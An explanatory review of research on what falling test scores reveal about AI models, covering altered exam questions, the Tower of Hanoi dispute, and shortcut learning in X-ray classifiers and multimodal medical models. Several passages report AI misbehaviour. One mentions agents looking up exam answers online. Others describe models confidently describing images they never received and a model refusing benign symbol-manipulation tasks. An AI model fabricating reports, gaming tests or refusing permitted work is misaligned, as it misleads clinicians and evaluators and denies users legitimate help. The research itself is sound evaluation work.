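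The paper presents the Circuit Alignment Score as a prediction from the model's weights alone, without data from the target domain. But computing it requires pictures from several other domains so that circuits can be compared. With only one domain, the rank correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A rival circuit-based method that uses target data reached a correlation of 0.98 on PACS for one network design, against 0.91 for the Circuit Alignment Score, though it did slightly worse on the other two collections.

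Banerjee and colleagues also bound the probability that a random sample of *M* domains ranks two models in the wrong order. This probability is at most σ²/(*Mm*²), where *m* is the difference between the models' scores averaged over all possible domains, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across domains. If σ and *m* are equal, the bound is one third for three domains and one thirtieth for thirty. Benchmarks such as PACS provide only three domains, and the domains a model encounters in use may not resemble a random sample from any population.

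The guarantee covers only the ranking of models by circuit alignment. To rank them by accuracy, the researchers assumed that a model with higher accuracy across domains than another also has higher average alignment. They proved that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable and distinct circuits, but for imperfect models they checked the assumption only empirically. That check was the rank correlation of 0.88, so the correlation is not independent support for the theory. It is also below 1, so either the assumption fails for some pairs of models or three domains are too few to rank them correctly.

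## Altered exam questions given to language models

Inspecting a circuit requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of the most capable models usually keep private. Anyone who can send a model questions can still test its strategy by altering them. Testers usually take exam questions that the model answers well, change them in a controlled way, and compare its scores on the two versions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats a large difference as a distinct type of failure, in which a model seems to perform adequately but small variations in the task show that its performance is unstable.

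Altering a question can make it harder, less clear or too long to answer, so a lower score does not directly show that the model was matching patterns instead of reasoning. Many researchers have still drawn that conclusion.

### Allowing for chance

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so their scores vary between attempts. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and a tester keeps only the questions it got right the first time. Its score on those questions will fall from 100 to about 90 per cent on a second attempt, even if the questions are unchanged. Comparing scores on the original and altered questions is therefore fair only if the model also answers the originals again.

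Pairing each altered question with its original helps to separate a real effect from chance. If *b* questions go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, accuracy over *n* questions falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and this figure typically varies by about √(*b* + *c*)/*n* through chance. If 8 of 100 questions go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points and the chance variation is about 3.3 points, so the alteration may have had no effect.

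### New questions, new numbers and extra clauses

Some of the early studies looked for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GSM8K, a collection of school word problems online since 2021, with GSM1k, a set of newly written problems of the same style and difficulty. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both.

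Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed a possible sign of contamination in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. People scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, but language models scored lower. The 2024 problems had been available for longer, so they were more likely to be in the training data.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem and tended to be lower when the numbers changed. A model that had memorised the original answers would show this pattern, but so would one that used the right method but sometimes made arithmetic errors. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues object to number changes in general because a wrong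 answer could come from a failure of either reasoning or calculation.

The researchers also added a clause that looked relevant but made no difference to the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that a clause of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

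Subtracting the small kiwis looks like reliance on a cue that no longer holds. In most school problems every number matters, so a rule that uses all of them works well until a problem includes an irrelevant number. But the question is also slightly odd. A careful reader may wonder why the writer mentioned the small kiwis unless they were not meant to count, and a model that reasons about the writer's intention could subtract them for that reason.

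Golsefid altered the same 100 problems to different degrees, producing 4,473 tests for four models. She defined a model's collapse point as the mildest level of alteration at which its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its score on the unaltered problems. A model that starts at 95 per cent collapses when it drops below 76 per cent. Rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of layout had little effect on the stronger models. Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o mini collapse but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, so by then the weakness that *GSM-Symbolic* had found depended on the model.

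All four models did badly in two conditions. One added instructions that conflicted with the problem, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. This result is hard to interpret because developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that obeyed the fake order may still have understood the arithmetic. The other condition gave the problem an impossible premise, such as someone giving away nine of their six apples, and the models calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. This is better evidence that the models calculated without considering what the numbers described.

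### Arithmetic in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for instance by having models add in base nine. GPT-4, then the leading model, was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much worse in base nine. The researchers called the altered tasks counterfactual tasks and included simple control questions to check that the models had understood the new rule.

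The control questions help to rule out that the models simply misread the task, but the models may still have done worse because they had less practice with base nine. People who learned to add in base ten are also slower and less accurate in base nine, even though they understand why carrying works. The result is consistent with a model that had learned "carry at ten" as a fixed step, and also with one that had learned a general procedure but applied it less reliably with unfamiliar digits. The same uncertainty applies to the models tested by Chen and colleagues that kept using the usual order of operations after being told of a new one.

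### A medical exam without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the correct choice, 68 questions remained. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

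Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice medical question helps distinguish two ways of solving it. A solver can rank the options by how well they fit the case and choose the best, which works whenever the right answer is listed. Or it can work out the diagnosis or treatment first and then look for it among the options. A solver that only ranks the options will choose the least bad one when the right answer is missing.

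But the altered questions are harder even for a solver who knows medicine. Recognising one correct treatment may be enough to answer the original question, whereas the altered one requires the solver to reject every treatment on the list, including some that a doctor might consider acceptable. Exam writers also seldom make "none of the others" the right answer, so a solver may have learned to avoid it. The large falls show that many of the models relied on the right option being present, but not how much of their remaining medical knowledge was sound. A comparison with doctors taking both versions would have made the falls easier to interpret.

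### Invented companies and people

Language models may answer questions about a document on a famous subject from memory, without reasoning about the text. To test this, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions about each. It replaced the people, companies, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones, following rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if the original reported 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Ten fictitious versions of each document gave 12,000 altered questions.

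Earlier researchers had compared factual and fictitious documents using different questions for each, so differences in question difficulty could have explained the whole gap. MemoReason keeps the question and the required steps the same for both. Because the 12 questions on one document are not independent, Tighidet and colleagues estimated chance variation by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random instead of single questions.

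All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. Scores fell most on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or reasoning about dates, typically by around 10 percentage points and by as much as 15.7. On arithmetic questions, six models' scores fell significantly, by between 4.7 and 7.2 points.

Tighidet and colleagues found that the models' mistakes rarely included the real-world answer, such as a date from Apollo for a question about an invented space programme. Answer lookup would have produced mistakes of this kind, so it was not the main cause of the errors, and familiar content helped the models in some other way.

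Unfamiliar names may lower scores by making the document harder to read, with little effect on the reasoning itself. In the same results, two models lost at least as many points on questions that only asked them to find a fact stated in the text as on reasoning questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points on both kinds, and Olmo 3 7B Think lost 9.3 on the fact-finding questions and 8.1 on the reasoning questions. A person would also find it easier to keep track of the people in a passage about Apollo than in one full of invented names.

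### Questions written in a spiral or a snake

Golikov and colleagues applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, changing how the questions were written but not the mathematics. Some reversed the order of the words, some mixed two problems together word by word or letter by letter, and others wrote the text round the edge of a rectangle or back and forth across a grid. In nearly every case the researchers told the model how to undo the transformation, and a person with pen and paper could have undone it.

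| Model | Average loss of accuracy | Main reason given by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | Refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% | Failed to decode the text or to reason after decoding it |

Among the open models, the average loss reached 54 per cent, and some scored zero on the transformations that break words into letters. The two leading models that answered the questions were largely resilient. Claude's average score fell about as far as that of the weakest open models, but this was because it declined to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round them. Testers therefore need to read the answers as well as count them, so that they can tell refusals from wrong answers.

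The researchers conclude that training had fitted the open models' reasoning too closely to ordinary text, but the evidence is stronger for a problem with reading than for one with reasoning. Language models read and write text in chunks of several letters, called tokens, so a transformation that separates the letters changes nearly every token in the input. Gemini also scored 99 per cent on AIME 2024 when the text ran across the grid, but 65 per cent on the same problems when it ran down the columns. The researchers limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong, so a model that used all its tokens on decoding would fail without attempting the mathematics.

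Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding by giving models several ordinary problems to solve in one response and scoring only the last. Accuracy on the last problem still fell for every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. In the models they examined, the middle and later layers still directed 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. So a score can fall because the model has already written a lot of other text, even when the question is unchanged. Alterations that make a model write more may lower its score for this reason alone.

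### When a small change calls for another method

A more direct test of pattern matching changes a problem so that it looks the same but needs a different method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its difficult competition problems a simple variant and a hard one. Both stay close to the original wording, but only the hard variant needs a new method. The much easier problems below illustrate the idea.

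| Version | Question | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How many whole numbers up to 100 are divisible by 4? | 25 | Divide 100 by 4 |
| Simple variant | How many whole numbers up to 100 are divisible by 5? | 20 | Divide 100 by 5 |
| Hard variant | How many whole numbers up to 100 have exactly 4 divisors? | 32 | Count the numbers that are a product of two different primes or the cube of a prime |

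A model that recognised the form of the question and reused the old method would answer 25 to the hard variant. Huang and colleagues found that models scored lower on the hard variants, and identified this kind of reuse as one cause.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, examined whether the methods stayed the same. They divided the models' written solutions into steps and used another language model to label each step with one or more of eleven families of heuristics. In mathematics education, a heuristic is a purposeful move in solving a problem, such as working backward, trying particular cases or arguing by contradiction, not a partial rule of the kind found inside networks. The labels agreed moderately well with human annotators' labels.

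They then calculated the share of the labels that belonged to each family. To compare the shares *u* for one problem with the shares *v* for its variant, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*D*(*u*, *v*) = ½ Σ *u*<sub>h</sub> log₂(*u*<sub>h</sub>/*m*<sub>h</sub>) + ½ Σ *v*<sub>h</sub> log₂(*v*<sub>h</sub>/*m*<sub>h</sub>),

where *m* is the average of *u* and *v*, and the sums run over the families *h*. It is 0 when the two solutions have the same mix of heuristics and 1 when they have none in common.

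| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: simple | Accuracy: hard | Shift in heuristics: simple | Shift in heuristics: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
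| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models were less accurate on the hard variants, and all changed their mix of heuristics more for these than for the simple variants. This difference was already present in the first five steps. A fall in accuracy therefore does not show that a model kept using the same method.

The result is weaker as evidence that the models responded properly to the change. The extra shift was small for most models. If there were only two families of heuristics, going from an even split to 75 and 25 per cent would give a divergence of 0.049. Going to 80 and 20 per cent would give 0.073, about the difference between Nemotron's two figures. The averages also combine solved and unsolved problems. Qwen3-8B solved 84 per cent of the hard variants, so most of its shift could come from problems where it found the new method, while it reused the old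 method on some of the problems it got wrong. Song and colleagues accept that inappropriate reuse may still occur. Their labels describe what the model wrote, which may not match how it computed the answer.

### Eight disks and a river

The best-known dispute about what a falling score means began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, because the solver has to move the upper *n* − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then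 move the others back on top of it.

The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better when the prompt included the algorithm and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

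In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests failed to distinguish reasoning from writing out a long answer. The models had to write out every move, and some stopped early, saying that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. The table applies this estimate to puzzles of different sizes and gives the chance that a solver with 99.73 per cent accuracy on each move would finish without a mistake.

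| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Below 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Below 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Below 0.01% |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed the models 64,000 tokens, too few for a complete answer with 13 disks. They later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves uses only 4 per cent of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped because they misjudged how much they could write. That could explain the answers that broke off, but not the illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

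Later experiments also suggest that output limits are not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) restricted the puzzle to eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the token limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from where it had left off. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks, and usually made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

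Another explanation is that the models followed the correct procedure but made occasional errors. The last column of the table shows that a very small, constant error rate can produce something like a collapse, even if the strategy stays the same from five disks to ten. Random word choice could cause such errors, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. It did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 per cent with random choice.

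A constant error rate does not fit the results either. If half of all attempts went wrong within the first 40 moves regardless of the puzzle's size, the chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks would be about 58 per cent (0.5^(31/40)), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with 10. The models therefore became less reliable per move in some larger puzzles, whereas a solver that applied one procedure equally well at every size would not.

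In one test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A correct recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so these models could state the general procedure even though one of them had failed to write out the moves for eight disks.

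Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare answering with a program to using software in an exam that asks for integration by hand. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The program is therefore poor evidence of principled solving, since the model could have produced it by answer lookup. A mistake in the long list of moves doesn't show much either, because a person who fully understands the puzzle could also lose track somewhere in 255 moves.

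The critics had a stronger case on the river crossing puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had included larger numbers of pairs and scored every answer to them as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have got no credit. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew these cases, but replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings to solve.

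Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually solved puzzles with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the earlier models had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings without separating any pair. The result still shows that a model could repeat a simple scheme for nearly 200 steps, which contradicts the idea that length alone causes the collapse. The difficulty lay in finding a route when few exist, or in keeping track of a position that changes with every move.

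The sceptics had found that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure on problems beyond a moderate size. Their critics were right that some of the items were invalid and that an incomplete or faulty list of moves does not show what a model understands. Neither the failures nor the successes settled whether the models had been matching patterns. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on river crossings than on the Tower of Hanoi because the web has fewer examples of river crossings, but they could not examine the training data of the closed models.

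### How long the findings lasted

All these results describe particular models, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models. It used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to show how each effect had changed.

A claim counted as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. For example, if the altered questions originally lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, the claim would expire when the trend in that loss fell to 10 points. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. Most of the claims had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

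Five of the nine claims about reasoning had expired. The failures that had largely disappeared include arithmetic in other bases, once a standard example of reciting without understanding. Findings often expire before they are published. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

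In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that starts from B. The models they tested could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name her son. This suggests that models store such facts in one direction, much as a telephone directory makes it easy to find a number from a name but not a name from a number. Queen and Zou include the reversal curse among several weaknesses that have become smaller but still exist.

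The failure at base-nine arithmetic vanished within two years, so it was not a permanent limit of language models, and anyone who cited it as proof of one was mistaken. The 2023 results may still have described the models of that year correctly. Newer models may also have improved because they were trained on the published tests. Base-nine addition is easy to train for once it is a well-known test, and a model trained on thousands of examples may have learned a second fixed rule, "carry at nine", without learning any more about why one carries. To find out, a tester would need another rule that the model has not been trained on.

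Queen and Zou judge whether a claim has expired by the trend across their whole panel of small and large models, so an expired claim can still hold for individual models. A person who relies on a small model may still encounter a failure that has disappeared from the largest.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination could explain almost any exam result, because a tester can rarely search a model's training data, but it cannot explain a correct solution to a problem that no one had solved before. In that case there is no existing solution for the model to recall from memory or look up on the web, as some agents do with exam answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple paper's critique with one such case from May 2026, when a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single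 attempt.

A reader or a proof-checking program can also verify every step of the reasoning in a proof, whereas someone taking an ordinary exam can choose the right option or write down the right number for a bad reason. The last-digit rule, for example, could not have produced a valid proof that 47 + 38 is 85.

A sceptic can reply that one cannot tell from a valid proof how the model found it. The model may have tried many combinations of known techniques, guided by partial rules about which ones tend to work, and kept the one that worked. The search would then still be a form of pattern matching, even though the proof is sound. A critic of this view can answer that mathematicians also work largely by recombining known techniques, and that a search with a reliable check at the end can solve kinds of problems it has never met. Millière and Rathkopf judge a procedure by the range of cases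 it can handle, and solving open problems extends that range well beyond the training data.

A single new proof shows that a model can solve a research problem, but not how often it fails on problems of similar difficulty, and failed attempts get much less attention. A model that solves a research problem may still get an easy question wrong when someone adds an irrelevant clause to it. It may use a flexible search to find a new proof but a quick rule to answer a school question that looks familiar, so testers have to examine each kind of task separately.

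## Failures and answer lookup in systems at work

A task can also change without a tester altering it, for example when a hospital starts using software trained on patients elsewhere. Chest X-rays provide some of the best-documented cases, because researchers can collect films from several hospitals and compare the results.

### A classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

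A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92 per cent of the pooled test X-rays with pneumonia, but only about 20 per cent of those without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, using no information about the lungs, has an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

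Another network, trained to identify the hospital each film came from, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell films from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films.

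These findings show that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, but not that it did. The Indiana films also differed in other ways. All came from outpatients and only 39 showed pneumonia, while Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. To test whether the network used the hospital as a cue, the researchers drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed how common pneumonia was at each while keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent.

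| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on data from the hospitals they were trained on, and the wider the gap between those scores and their Indiana scores. The Indiana scores are imprecise because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases, but this gap is clear in every unbalanced set. The networks had learned a cue that pooling the data had made predictive, as happened with colour in Colored MNIST.

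### Marks on COVID-19 films

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH.

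The networks did well on new films from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia films, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, had a similar drop in performance on films from the original sources. Simpler networks had the gap too. The gap remained when the researchers counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs do not fully explain it.

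Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer often highlighted the letters marking left and right, which differed in style between the sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative film, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds as much in the negative film, and none lowered them as much in the positive one.

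The films did contain real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative films look positive, it changed the lungs as well as the markers. But they concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance.

They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front or back, both at the hospitals they were trained on and at new ones. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 at both, a classifier that relies on it will pass the external test.

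It is unclear whether these classifiers affected any patients. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

Performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which included X-rays taken up to almost a year later. The disease, the patients or the way staff took the X-rays may have changed, but the two scores are not enough to tell which of these caused the drop.

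Removing visible marks may not be enough either, because some shortcuts cannot be cropped out of the picture. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that the contrast and sharpness of a film can serve as shortcuts, because both depend on the equipment and its settings.

Researchers can identify the cue behind a failure only by changing that cue and keeping everything else the same, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence and DeGrave and colleagues did with markers. Developers often omit this step. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, which presents a newer COVID-19 classifier, reports a test at an independent hospital but acknowledges that it includes no targeted checks, such as masking the markers or the area outside the lungs.

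### Imaging questions answered without the image

Many newer medical systems are multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Researchers can test whether such a model needs the image by leaving it out, which is a simple partial-input test.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with diagnostic questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *PathoJev* (2026) compared two models for microscope images of tissue, and *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model on pictures of operations. Outside medicine, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) did the same with 522 questions that require intuitive visual reasoning.

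| Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *JAMA* cases | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | NEJM cases | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | 175 NEJM cases that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| PathoJev-9B | Tissue images (PathVQA) | 94.6% | 62.1% |
| PathoJev-27B | Tissue images (PathVQA) | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | What the surgeon is doing | 79.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Intuitive visual reasoning | 53.6% | 6.6% |

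A model can score well without the image and not be using a shortcut, because the journal questions include a short description of the patient, and a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from that. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians select 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Guessing would score 20 per cent on these, but GPT-5 scored 37.7 per cent without the images.

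Some of GPT-5's advantage came from the wrong options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20 per cent. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9 per cent, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out. The original options may have hinted at the right answer, or the model may have memorised published questions together with their options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 per cent without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the appropriate response when the image is missing.

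The two PathoJev models score almost the same with the image, but the larger one can get most of the answers from the text alone. Tests also differ in how much the text reveals about the answers. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), a blank image cut the accuracy of five models by roughly 25 per cent, while the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* were nearly impossible without the picture. GPT-6 Astra answered 67 of those questions correctly at least once in three attempts without the picture, but only 4 all three times, so most of its successes were probably lucky guesses.

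In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six tests, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio can mislead because guessing also earns marks. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80 per cent with the image and guesses without it would score about 50 per cent, and so keep 62.5 per cent of its accuracy.

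Asadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on more than half a million multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The wording of the questions therefore contained enough cues for the model to outscore radiologists who looked at the X-rays.

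When asked about images they had not been given, the leading models confidently described them more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from these missing images often included melanoma and heart attacks. If an upload failed in a hospital, a model could therefore produce a confident report on a scan it never received.

Asadi and colleagues also "cleaned" three tests by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the cleaned version of a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. The lower score probably understates its ability to interpret images, since random guessing among five options would score 20 per cent. All three models had failed the remaining questions on the text alone, so a model that combined misleading text with the picture would do especially badly.

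### Swapping one patient's film for another's

A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is there. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they kept the question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the right answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect reader would keep its answer when the right answer stayed the same and change it when the right answer was reversed.

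| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same right answer | Correct answers changed, opposite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

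The first three models used the film, but when it showed the opposite finding, they still gave about half of their originally correct answers. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's model changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so it reacted to the film but not to the finding it showed. The text-only model outscored both LLaVA-Med and Mistral's model.

The text-only model nearly always answered yes, so it scored 91.8 per cent on a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than any of the multimodal models that used the film. On questions that required the film, the three models that used it did better than the text-only one. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent.

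Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed between 17.5 and 33.5 per cent of the three models' correct answers, compared with 9.6 to 15.3 per cent when they hid a similar region elsewhere. The marked region therefore affected some answers, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was hidden.

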